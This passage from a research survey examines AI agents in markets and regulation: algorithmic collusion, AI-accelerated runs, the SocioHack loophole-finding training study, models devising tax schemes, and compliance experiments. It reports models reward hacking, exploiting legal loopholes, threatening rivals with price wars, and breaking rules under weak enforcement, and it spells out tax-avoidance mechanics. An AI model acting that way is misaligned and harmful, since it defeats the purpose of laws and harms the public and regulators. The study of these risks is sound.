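All the speculators ran the same program with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues describe as helpful for collusion but not strictly necessary. They also argue that no speculator would want to upgrade to a better program, because its rivals would follow until little profit was left for anyone. This argument is weak because it assumes that firms will give up an immediate advantage for fear of later competition, which is the very point in doubt. The audit of pricing programs by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found large gains from exploiting a settled rival, which gives firms a good reason to upgrade.

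### Bubbles and runs

The same three economists have also studied programs that plan ahead. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, these programs are speculators who trade alongside trend-followers, who buy after the price has gone up, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price. According to Goldstein, when an asset's value rises from, say, 100 to 110, the programs learn to buy together and push the price well past 110, which draws in the trend-followers. The programs then sell to the trend-followers as the price returns to 110. They do this without exchanging messages, and the market becomes more volatile.

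Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets because these programs, unlike human subjects, can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That removes one source of error, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one, for example by having too many trend-followers or too few rivals willing to bet against the bubble. The argument also doesn't apply to language models, which often recognised the vending-machine games as simulations.

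In a crisis, the quick gain is getting out before everyone else. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model institutions that must decide whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or to stay. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs when enough institutions get out to exceed the system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. People who try to get out succeed with probability p, because they are slow, while AI traders always succeed. If AI traders make up a share μ of the market, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

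(c ÷ b) × ((1 − μ) × p + μ)

Suppose c is half of b, and human traders get out in time in 60% of cases. With only human traders, the threshold is 0.3. If half of the traders are AI agents, it rises to 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the second. The threshold rises because the AI agents are better at getting out, not because they are greedier or more fearful than people. Every successful exit leaves the remaining institutions more exposed.

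In the model, better information doesn't move the threshold, but it makes the response closer to all-or-nothing because nearly everyone sees which side of the threshold the system is on. If AI traders also rely on the same data and similar models, a shared signal can set off a run that would not otherwise have happened. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, although they also think AI can stabilise markets when shocks are mild.

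It is uncertain how alike the agents would be. A researcher who had compared two kinds of AI investor told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that Q-learning programs tended to move together, often by all pulling their money out early. Language-model investors stayed closer to what economic theory recommends and didn't overreact, but their behaviour as a group was harder to predict.

Evidence from real funds doesn't yet settle the question. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, used American regulatory filings to compare investment advisers that disclose using AI with those that don't. They found no sign that returns moved more closely together among funds whose advisers disclosed AI use. During market stress, these funds may have sold more of the same assets, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell. The filings also don't show which advisers use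 the same model, or whether a model made the decisions. Sorting the advisers was also difficult, because two AI classifiers that applied the same rule to the disclosures agreed only weakly.

### Whether more patient agents would help

The obvious way to discourage agents from pursuing quick gains is to make them value the future more. In the example at the start of this section, any discount factor above 0.91 makes the practice unattractive.

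The best support for this idea comes from a simulated energy reserve. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each time with four copies of the same model acting as electricity users who also produce some of their own power. Each agent's goal was to keep its own supply running. In the scarcest condition, the four together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from a shared reserve that could renew at most 9.17. To keep the reserve healthy, each would have had to take about a sixth less than it needed. Instead, their combined requests in the first 12 rounds averaged about 11.1 kilowatt-hours a round across the three models, and the reserve ran down.

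Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what purely self-interested users would do in the same setting. They measured depletion by how far, on average, the reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest. This shortfall ranged from 39% to 58% for the language models. For the self-interested users, it was 58% with a discount factor of 0.90 and zero for more patient users with a factor of 0.95. In this setting, enough patience would have protected the reserve without any concern for others.

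But the agents already had a long-term goal. They had been told to maintain supply for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future capacity. They still behaved like impatient users, perhaps because they didn't work out the combined effect of their requests. Telling a language model to consider the long term may not change what it does.

Patience also helps only with costs that the agent itself bears. The energy users bore enough of the later shortage for a discount factor of 0.95 to be enough. In the table above, an agent that bears a fifth of the cost needs a discount factor of at least 0.98, and if outsiders bear all of it, no amount of patience makes a difference. Installing a patient agent also helps little if the operator will replace it after a bad quarter, so the review period has to be longer too.

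The more serious problem is that patience also helps sellers keep prices high. The two lamp shops need a discount factor of only 0.57 to sustain the monopoly price, but an agent needs 0.91 to refuse the harmful practice. In this example, therefore, no discount factor rules out both overcharging and the harmful practice. Keppo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested language-model sellers. The patient pair kept prices well above the competitive level, while the short-sighted pair did not.

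The results for trading are no more encouraging. Dou and colleagues found that greater patience increased collusion sustained by price triggers but had little effect on collusion caused by the learning bias. The speculators who create bubbles make money because they look further ahead than the trend-followers who buy from them.

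## How agents find and use gaps in regulation

When a profitable practice harms outsiders, governments usually respond with a rule that forbids it or makes it expensive. A profit-seeking agent can then gain by continuing the practice in any way that satisfies the rule's wording.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for satisfying the text of a law without serving its purpose, which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They explain its appeal with figures for the EU's AI Act. Compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for an AI system, while breaking the Act can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so avoision is often a firm's cheapest option.

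### Three ways around a rule

People worked out the main ways to exploit gaps in regulation long before AI agents existed. One is to relabel a restricted activity as an exempt one. International whaling rules exempt scientific research, and Yew and colleagues cite Japan's use of this exemption to kill about 330 whales a year for "research".

Another way to use a gap is to move the activity to a different jurisdiction. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) uses the example of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which saved multinational companies billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020. In simplified form, a group put its patents in a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda. Ireland didn't tax the company because it was managed elsewhere, and Bermuda had no corporate income tax. A second Irish company sold to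 customers and paid most of the revenue to the first as licence fees. The fees went through a Dutch company because European and Dutch rules left payments by that route almost untaxed.

A firm can also restructure or time an activity around a threshold, such as the end of the tax year. Suppose a trader has made a profit of 100 and places two opposite bets on the same price. By December, one bet has lost 100 and the other has gained as much. The trader closes the losing bet in December and the winning one in January. This year's taxable profit drops to zero, and the tax on the gain comes due a year later, when the trader can do the same again. This pair of bets is called a straddle, and the US Congress eventually restricted its use. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collected 36 past American tax schemes, 10 of which relied on pushing tax into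 later years.

### Why a written rule resembles a reward function

In reinforcement learning, software scores what a model does using a formula called the reward function, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The formula can only count things that are easy to measure, so a model sometimes learns to raise the score without doing what the developers intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

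Liu, Mou and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) that regulations have the same weakness. A regulation defines measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but states its purpose only in part. For example, a hospital judged on how many patients it discharges can improve its figures by sending people home too early, even if many of them soon return. An online seller can ship empty parcels to create tracking records that make false orders look real.

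The comparison is weaker when a court can look beyond a law's wording. An agent receives its reward whenever the formula is satisfied, whereas a judge can consider what a law was for and reject a scheme that fits the text. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish tax schemes that are correct from those that are merely viable, which have enough legal basis to avoid a penalty even if they would lose in court. A viable scheme can still be profitable because the tax office may never examine it.

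### Early searches of tax law

In the simulated economy of *The AI Economist* (2020), learning agents with no knowledge of tax advice discovered how to lower their taxes by earning a lot in one tax period and little in the next. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 50 earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 50 in each of two periods pays 40 in total. If it earns 100 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 30.

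To search a simplified version of real law, Fratrič and colleagues translated about a dozen legal sources into code and gave their program a company with fixed revenue in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The program could create subsidiaries, license a patent and transfer its ownership. Under neutral tax rules, every structure that did the same business would have kept roughly the same profit, but profits fell in sharp steps from one group of structures to the next. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law covering low-tax places such as Bermuda, a scheme known as the "Dutch sandwich". The search was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers had chosen the sources with this scheme in mind.

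Language models can work from the legal text itself. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models from 2024 the facts, goals and relevant law behind each of their 36 schemes, but none of the steps. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It also uses a straddle, but avoids the restrictions on straddles by closing both bets in the same tax year. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of an investment fund. The fund closes the losing bet at a loss of 100, and the taxpayer's share of the loss is 90. The other investors put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share of the fund to 10%. The fund then closes the winning bet at a gain of 100, and the taxpayer's share of the gain is 10. The taxpayer reports a net loss of 80, although the fund has broken even.

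ChatGPT's tax strategy would probably lose in court, according to the researchers quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), though they also call it a "wake-up call" about tax revenue. The newer models they tested were also poor at checking whether schemes would work. When the researchers changed one step in each of 36 schemes so that it could not work, Claude Sonnet 4 still judged 20 of them viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and OpenAI's o3 12. An agent that acts without approval might therefore rely on a loophole that doesn't exist.

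### How SocioHack works

In all the language-model tests described so far, the researchers asked for a tax strategy. Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether training a model to score well would lead it to find loopholes that nobody had asked for.

Thirty-two of the rule sets are based on real rules with a documented loophole, such as drug-patent law or an airline's ticket conditions, without the amendments that later closed it. GPT-5.1 wrote another 20 with planted loopholes, which people then checked and refined. It also rewrote those 20 as the rules of invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model couldn't rely on recognising a familiar institution.

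The model in training was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. It sees the rules, its role and task, the list of outcomes that earn or lose points, and any patches so far. A patch is a new rule that forbids a loophole the model has already used. The model doesn't see which actions the simulation recognises or how they change the outcome, so it can't search for a loophole by combining actions at random. Each round then runs as follows:

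1. The model writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to actions on the hidden list, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
3. The software converts the points into a reward. A plan that violates a patch gets nothing. Any other valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank within the group.
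4. Training makes plans with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.
5. Gemini writes a patch for each loophole the model has used successfully, and the patch joins the rules for the next round.

After ten rounds, the model has written 60 plans. Its instructions don't mention loopholes, but patches remove each exploit once it has worked and a record score brings a higher reward, so training pushes the model towards new exploits.

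### A loophole in airline tickets

In one of the historical systems, the model plans a trip for an airline passenger. Each dollar saved earns one point, and reaching the destination earns 50.

Suppose a direct ticket to a large hub airport costs $300. A ticket to a smaller city, with a change of planes at that hub, costs $180 because airlines compete harder for passengers to the smaller city. A passenger going to the hub can buy the cheaper ticket and leave the airport there, which travellers call hidden-city ticketing. This saves $120, so the plan scores 170 points instead of 50. The passenger has paid for every flight, but the airline's prices no longer separate the two kinds of customer as intended.

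The trained model recommended looking for such itineraries, along with several other ways to save. It also suggested taking only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the final city on the ticket, and not linking unusual bookings to a frequent-flyer account. According to the judging model, this single plan matched nine of the ten amendments airlines had made to close such loopholes.

That result is impressive, but it also shows that a broad plan can do well on the test. The plan reads like a list of travel tips, each of which can match a different amendment. Liu and colleagues' definition also requires a loophole to comply with the rules. It is debatable whether this plan does, because keeping a booking off a frequent-flyer account helps only if the airline would object to the booking.

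### What the recall figures show

Recall is the share of the real amendments that match at least one of the model's strategies. Precision is the share of the model's strategies that match at least one amendment. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three methods that also produced 60 plans, but without training. One had the original model write all 60 at once, another added patches between rounds, and the third repeatedly combined and altered the best plans.

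| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, training gave the best result on both measures. But the untrained model, when asked for high-scoring plans, recovered more than half of the amendments by writing 60 of them, and training added only 7.5 percentage points. This makes the finding more worrying in one respect, since a firm could get most of the loopholes without training a model.

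In the other two groups, training wasn't the best method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted loopholes, which leave little else to find once a model has found the main one. Another reason could be that Qwen had memorized the historical loopholes from news reports and policy documents. Still, models seem to learn something more general from training than a list of famous cases. A model trained only on the historical systems later beat models trained directly on the other two groups by more than 15 points.

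Gemini 3 Flash also labelled which strategies matched which amendments, so Liu and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 100 pairs. Two people labelled each pair and agreed on 83, and a third settled the rest. Gemini agreed with the final human label on 93. Its errors included both false matches and missed ones. For example, it missed a plan to build a regional airline entirely from nineteen-seat aircraft, although the amendment had closed a gap for planes with fewer than thirty seats.

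The researchers checked the scoring of plans separately, because the model might have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. People who reviewed how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions accepted its reading in 89.8% of their judgements. The researchers also showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would rate higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't targeting the simulator's scoring. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since training can change what a model writes without enabling it to predict its own score.

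A larger limitation is that all the outcomes are simulated. Liu and colleagues wrote the formulas that link actions to results, but a real official might refuse an application or sue. They present the findings as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of economic damage.

### Why patching did not settle the matter

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems to see whether the rules would eventually become secure. The model kept finding loopholes, between 12 and 65 in each system. The drug-patent rules had 58 patches by the end.

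Many patches banned what the last plan had visibly done without fixing the reason it worked. For example, if the authority bans the handling fee that the lamp shop uses to get around a price cap, the shop can add a compulsory packaging fee instead. A better patch would cap the total that a customer has to pay. In SocioHack, later plans often used the same exploit as earlier ones but described it in language closer to that of the patches.

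Patching seems to have made loopholes less profitable without stopping the model from looking for them. The highest scores came in the first half of training in four systems and exactly halfway through in the fifth, and later loopholes tended to earn less. In the last round, none of the model's plans passed the checks in four of the five systems. One round is weak evidence that those systems were secure, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that patching and loophole-finding would stay evenly matched indefinitely.

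Heavier penalties made even less difference. Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the historical ones. This may be partly because the reward depends on how plans rank against each other. A heavier penalty matters only if it changes that order, and a plan that never triggers the penalty is unaffected.

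Refusals didn't help much either. The model often refused when the researchers told it outright to hack the system, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high score, even though the resulting plans used the same kinds of loophole.

### From one agent's loophole to common practice

SocioHack trains one model at a time, and no rivals react to what the model does. In a market, a loophole that one agent finds could become common practice in at least three ways.

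The simplest reason many agents might find the same loophole at once is that they run on the same model. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects most agents to be built on a handful of base models, which would make their actions highly correlated. Suppose each of 100 firms has an agent with a 2% chance of finding a certain loophole this month. If the agents search independently, two will find it on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If they are all copies that reason identically, there is a 98% chance that none will find it and a 2% chance that all of them will. A shared model therefore makes discovery less likely, but the consequences are more sudden because many firms can find the loophole at the same time.

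Using different models might not prevent this. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other open models, two from Alibaba and two from Google, and each recovered 46% to 52% of the historical amendments. They don't report how much the models' discoveries overlapped, but some overlap is likely because all the models were recovering amendments from the same set.

Agents can also imitate one another. In the example of unrelated agents, the other 98 might copy the two that found the loophole. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants and were told about an environmental rule on suppliers. Suppliers with the right certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the models learned that a peer had escaped an audit, two complied significantly less often. Compliance fell by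 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok 4.1 Fast. News that a peer had been fined had a stronger effect in the other direction. With weak enforcement, it raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. However, the study tested whether single agents would break a rule, not whether a population would learn to use a loophole.

Finally, operators may keep the agents that earn the most, however they earn it. AI developers could unintentionally speed this up by training their next model on what worked for customers. A loophole found by one firm's agent could then reach every firm that installs the update. Liu and colleagues see this feedback as a reason to be cautious about training on results from real use.

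Secrecy can slow the spread of loopholes. Unlike a high price, a loophole is profitable even if nobody else uses it, and its user may want to keep it secret because wide use attracts the authorities' attention. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note how closely tax advisers guard their plans. But secrecy won't stop copies of the same model from finding the loophole independently.

There is little direct evidence on the whole process. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), which covers agents that trade digital assets, lists the risk from many agents sharing similar decision rules as an open problem. SocioHack makes it plausible that a single agent could discover loopholes, but how far and how fast their use would then spread through a market must mostly be inferred.

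### Releasing a technology to change the rules

An agent may also be able to influence which rule it faces. Suppose firms A and B must divide 100 between them, and A makes the opening offer. A regulator wants the most equal division and can choose whether the firms may exchange messages. A then releases a new bargaining tool that helps the side making the opening offer, but the tool works only by sending persuasive messages.

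| Rule | Division before the release | Division after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | 50 for A, 50 for B | 60 for A, 40 for B |
| No messages | 54 for A, 46 for B | 54 for A, 46 for B |

Before the release, the regulator allows messages, and each firm gets 50. After the release, allowing messages would produce a gap of 20, so the regulator bans them, and the gap is 8. Nobody uses the tool, because it is useless without messages, but A still gets 54 instead of 50.

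Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, found outcomes like this in simulations. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain, trade or persuade on their behalf, and a regulator picks the market rules. The researchers calculated the results from a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models.

In the main example, the regulator first chooses a market with a fairness score of 1.00, where Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases another model. If the market stayed the same, she would use that model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore moves to a different market with a score of 0.990. Neither side uses the new model there, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

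Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 simulated games in which they added one model to those available. In about a third of the cases where the addition helped one party and hurt the other, neither party used the new model. Opportunities to gain from adding an unused model were therefore common in these simulations, but the researchers added the models themselves, so the results don't show that agents would recognise and exploit such opportunities.

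They recommend that regulators keep updating market rules as new technology appears. When the simulated regulator left the rules unchanged, its chosen measure got worse in roughly 40% of cases. But in the small game above, updating the rule is what lets A benefit from a tool it never uses. Leaving the rule unchanged would be even worse for B, because A would use the tool and take 60. The regulator could restore the equal division by banning the tool and still allowing messages, but it would need the power to ban the tool and would have to understand what the tool does.

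The regulator in these simulations also calculates every outcome correctly and pursues a single goal. A real regulator would probably respond more slowly and less predictably, which would make it harder to manipulate in this way.

### Letting rule-makers search first

Several of these researchers see loophole-finding models as a tool for governments. Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023) describes plans for Shelter Check, a system that would read a proposed tax law and warn its drafters about unintended consequences. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have since given all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the US tax authority but have published only five. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a rule with a trained model before it takes effect.

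This could be valuable, because closing a gap before anyone has used it should be easier than taking away an established advantage. A recall of 61% would also mean catching many problems that legislators have historically discovered only after someone exploited them. However, the rule-maker still has to find every important gap, because a firm needs only one.

The rule-maker also has to check what the model finds. Each of the 36 tax schemes took at least nine hours of expert work to build and verify, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour. Models couldn't replace the experts in that study because the models' grades for whole strategies agreed poorly with the expert's. A firm can sometimes skip this work by trying the scheme and hoping nobody examines it.

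Import AI's *Reward hacking society, RSI data from Anthropic; and RL-based quadcopter racing* (2026) predicts that automated exploitation will lead to an "institutional DDoS", named after attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests. An office that could judge a few unusual schemes a year might have to deal with thousands.

Finding a gap also doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it. In SocioHack's drug-patent system, the model first found loopholes that the United States had closed through a law in 2003 and a Supreme Court ruling in 2013. It then found others, including making small changes to a drug to extend its protection. Bills to limit those practices were already before Congress but had not passed as of 2026. AI could help lawmakers most with gaps that nobody has noticed, but it would do little about gaps that stay open because lawmakers disagree or because someone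 benefits from them.

### Whether agents can respect a law's purpose

If authorities can't close every gap, it would help to have agents that don't use the ones that remain. Kolt sets out two views of why anyone obeys the law. In one, associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, the law should be designed for a "bad man" who cares only about material consequences and obeys when the expected punishment outweighs the gain from breaking it. In the other, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a working legal system also take an "internal point of view", using rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct.

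Kolt argues that punishment will fail against an agent told to seek "maximum profit legally", an instruction the security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined. The agent would look for strategies that break no law, and some might be too complicated for people to notice. An agent with an internal point of view might respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter. Kolt leaves open whether anyone can build such an agent, partly because AI agents tend to exploit whatever test developers use to measure success.

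The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues suggests that current models differ in this respect. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt said that a regulation required certified suppliers and didn't mention a fine. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The cheapest certified supplier cost exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative, so an unlikely fine of that size was worth risking. Compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely. Gemini seems to have treated the fine as a price, as Holmes's bad man would.

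GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick complied at least 90% of the time under the same wording, whatever the prompt said about fines. That looks closer to Hart's view. But with more neutral wording and weak enforcement, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models, including these three.

The experiment also tested only whether models obeyed a clear requirement. An agent could pass and still use every loophole it found, because a loophole satisfies the rule's wording. To respect a rule's purpose, an agent must notice when a plan defeats that purpose. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It did better when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical issue than when the problem was an ambiguous procedure.

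Even people can find it hard to identify a regulation's purpose. The EU's AI Act, for example, is meant both to encourage innovation and to protect people's health, safety and rights. A firm that uses the Act's research exemption to avoid safety requirements might defeat one of these aims while claiming to serve the other. An agent would need some way to decide which aim matters more, and its operator would have a stake in that decision. A firm whose agent declines to use a profitable loophole also gives up money that a rival's agent may take.

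## Why the agents themselves stay in a coordinated pattern

An agent keeps using a loophole because it is profitable whatever the other agents do. Some shared patterns are harder to explain. A lamp shop that charges the monopoly price could earn more this round by undercutting its rival. A group of agents can also keep to a practice that earns each of them less than an available alternative.

Agents may stay in a coordinated pattern because of punishment, meaning that the others would respond to a departure in a way that leaves the departing agent worse off. They may also stay because of mismatch. Nobody retaliates, but a departure fails because the others carry on as before, as when a shop sends its orders in a format that its suppliers' software can't read. Or they may stay out of habit, although they could leave without losing anything, or even at a profit.

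Coordination sustained by punishment or mismatch is an equilibrium, because no agent gains by departing alone, but coordination sustained by habit is not. Punishment no longer deters departures if rivals can't see them or can't respond in time. Hiding departures doesn't resolve mismatch, because enough agents have to move together. Neither approach works against habit, because nothing outside the agent sustains it.

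A high price alone doesn't show which of these is at work. Claude Opus 4.8 was using punishment when it threatened other vending machines with a price war. The four all-Gemini markets stuck at a price of 3.00 look more like habit. Under the demand formula in that experiment, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the other three stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round. Even if the cut had sent all four back to the competitive price permanently, the seller would have been better off, because all four were earning less than half the competitive profit. Many of the Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited also passed up large gains, so the threat of punishment can't fully explain their prices either.

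### A better practice that nobody adopts alone

Suppose a group of shops and wholesalers use agents to trade with one another, and each agent deals with all the others equally often. The agents can place orders using an old practice or a better one. If both agents in a deal use the old practice, each earns 2. If both use the better one, each earns 3. If they use different practices, the order fails and both earn 0.

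Let p be the share of the other agents that use the better practice. An agent that uses it too earns 3p on average, and an agent that keeps to the old practice earns 2(1 − p). Switching pays when

3p > 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.4. An agent therefore switches only if more than 40% of the others do. If 30% have switched, the better practice earns 0.9 and the old one 1.4. At 50%, the better practice earns 1.5 and the old one only 1.0.

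Even if every agent knows that they would all earn 50% more with the better practice, none has a reason to switch first. Even a patient agent has no reason to switch alone, because it would earn 0 in every round until others switched too. The same arithmetic explains network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it.

Messages are more useful in the ordering game than between sellers who want to fix a price. A seller can profit by promising a high price and then undercutting anyone who believes the promise. In the ordering game, an agent has no reason to announce a switch it doesn't intend to make, because a partner who believed the announcement would switch alone and the two would fail to match. The difficulty is reaching enough agents and getting them to expect that the others will act on the announcement too.

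The threshold also depends on what agents earn when their practices differ. Suppose the old practice still earns 1.5 when the other agent uses the better one, perhaps because the old software can recover part of the order. Switching is then profitable only if more than 57% of the other agents have switched. A practice that works acceptably with any partner is harder to displace, even if it isn't the best available.

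### How rare mistakes move a population

If no agent gains by switching first, random mistakes can still be enough to start a change, as two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* showed. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) describes players who each know only part of what others have done, choose the best reply to that partial record, and occasionally make a mistake. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), practices that are doing well spread through a finite population, while random changes of practice, called mutations, can occur in every period.

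Consider six agents that all start with the old practice. In each round, an agent chooses the best reply to what the other five did in the previous round, and keeps its current practice if both would pay the same. Each agent also has an independent 1% chance per round of using the other practice by mistake. One or two mistakes in a round don't spread, because the new practice pays no more than the old one when two of the other five agents use it, which is exactly 40%. But if three or more agents err in the same round, the rest see that at least 60% of the others have switched, and they follow. The chance of this is about 1 in 51,000 per round.

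Going back is harder because, once all six use the better practice, four have to err in the same round before the others return to the old one. The chance of that is about 1 in 6.8 million. In the long run, the group therefore spends more than 99% of its time on the better practice. If mistakes are ten times rarer, both changes take longer to happen, and the change back becomes about ten times rarer relative to the change forward. As the probability of a mistake approaches zero, the share of time spent on the better practice approaches 100%. Young calls the equilibrium that remains in this limit stochastically stable.

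Agents can settle on a practice that earns everyone less than the alternative would. For games with two players and two practices, Kandori and colleagues found that a large population ends up with the risk-dominant practice, which is the one an agent would choose if it expected half of the others to use each. In the original ordering game, the worst possible result is the same for both practices, so the risk-dominant one is also the one that pays more. But if the old practice earns 1.5 in a mismatch, it averages 1.75 when the others are evenly split, compared with 1.5 for the better practice. The population then spends nearly all its time on the old practice.

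Random mistakes also take much longer to dislodge a practice when there are more agents. With 11 agents instead of six, five have to err in the same round, and the chance of that falls to about 1 in 23 million. At one round an hour, the average wait rises from about six years to about 2,600. The required number of simultaneous mistakes grows in proportion to the population, so the probability shrinks roughly exponentially. In a market with hundreds of agents that all deal with one another, chance alone would practically never dislodge an established practice.

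One important assumption here is that every agent deals with every other. If agents trade mostly within small groups, a group of six can switch by itself and then influence its neighbours, so the change can spread in steps instead of needing hundreds of mistakes at once.

Another assumption is that mistakes are equally common under both practices. If agents err 10% of the time with the better practice because it is more complicated, four of the six will err in the same round about once every 800 rounds, returning the group to the old practice. Leaving the old practice usually takes much longer, so the group spends over 98% of its time there.

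The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. Six agents that run on the same model may all misread the same message in the same way. If their mistakes always coincided, the whole group would change practice about once in 100 rounds. A shared model can therefore make a group switch conventions, in either direction, much more often than the theory implies.

### Conventions among language models

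*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tests how language-model agents form conventions and what it takes to overturn them. It uses the naming game, in which agents try to choose the same name as their partner. In each step, two agents picked at random from a population of 24 each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

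Each agent remembers only its own last five encounters. Its prompt describes a game with one other player and doesn't mention a population, so an agent has no reason to aim for a shared convention. Still, with three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

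The letters were all worth the same, but some won much more often. Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each letter about equally often. Yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 of their runs, and Llama 2 did so in 36 of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40, which could be chance.

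The bias came from how agents reacted to a mixed record. After one encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept its letter if it had succeeded and switched if it had failed, and these reactions were nearly the same for both letters. The bias appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely records, M's share rose to 56%, and later encounters reinforced its lead. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed the bias.

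Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a settled convention held by starting populations in full agreement and then adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that converted the rest.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
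| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Without committed agents, the populations generally kept their convention for as long as the simulation ran. Llama 3.1 was the exception and abandoned Q immediately, even when Q was all its agents remembered. Claude had the least clear preference between the letters and needed the same number of committed agents to switch conventions in either direction. The figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs, with a memory of three encounters instead of five, so they aren't fully comparable with the rest.

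Since both letters have the same payoff, a simple calculation like the one for the ordering game would put the threshold at 50%. Committed agents can succeed below that threshold because they don't switch back. Suppose an ordinary agent follows the majority of its last five partners. If five of its 23 possible partners are committed, the chance that at least three of the last five were committed is about 1 in 14. If two are committed, it is about 1 in 170. Each ordinary agent that switches, even temporarily, then influences others. In the six-agent example, random mistakes have to coincide in a single round, whereas committed agents keep making the same choice until enough others have followed.

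Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, studied the same process with much simpler agents placed on a grid or in a network. An ordinary agent adopts whichever of two behaviours has been more common among its neighbours over the current round and a set number of past rounds. Committed agents never change their behaviour, but they can move through the network by swapping places with neighbours. In many versions, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran long enough. Movement sped up the change the most, while memory slowed it, because an agent with a longer record needs more contrary evidence before it switches.

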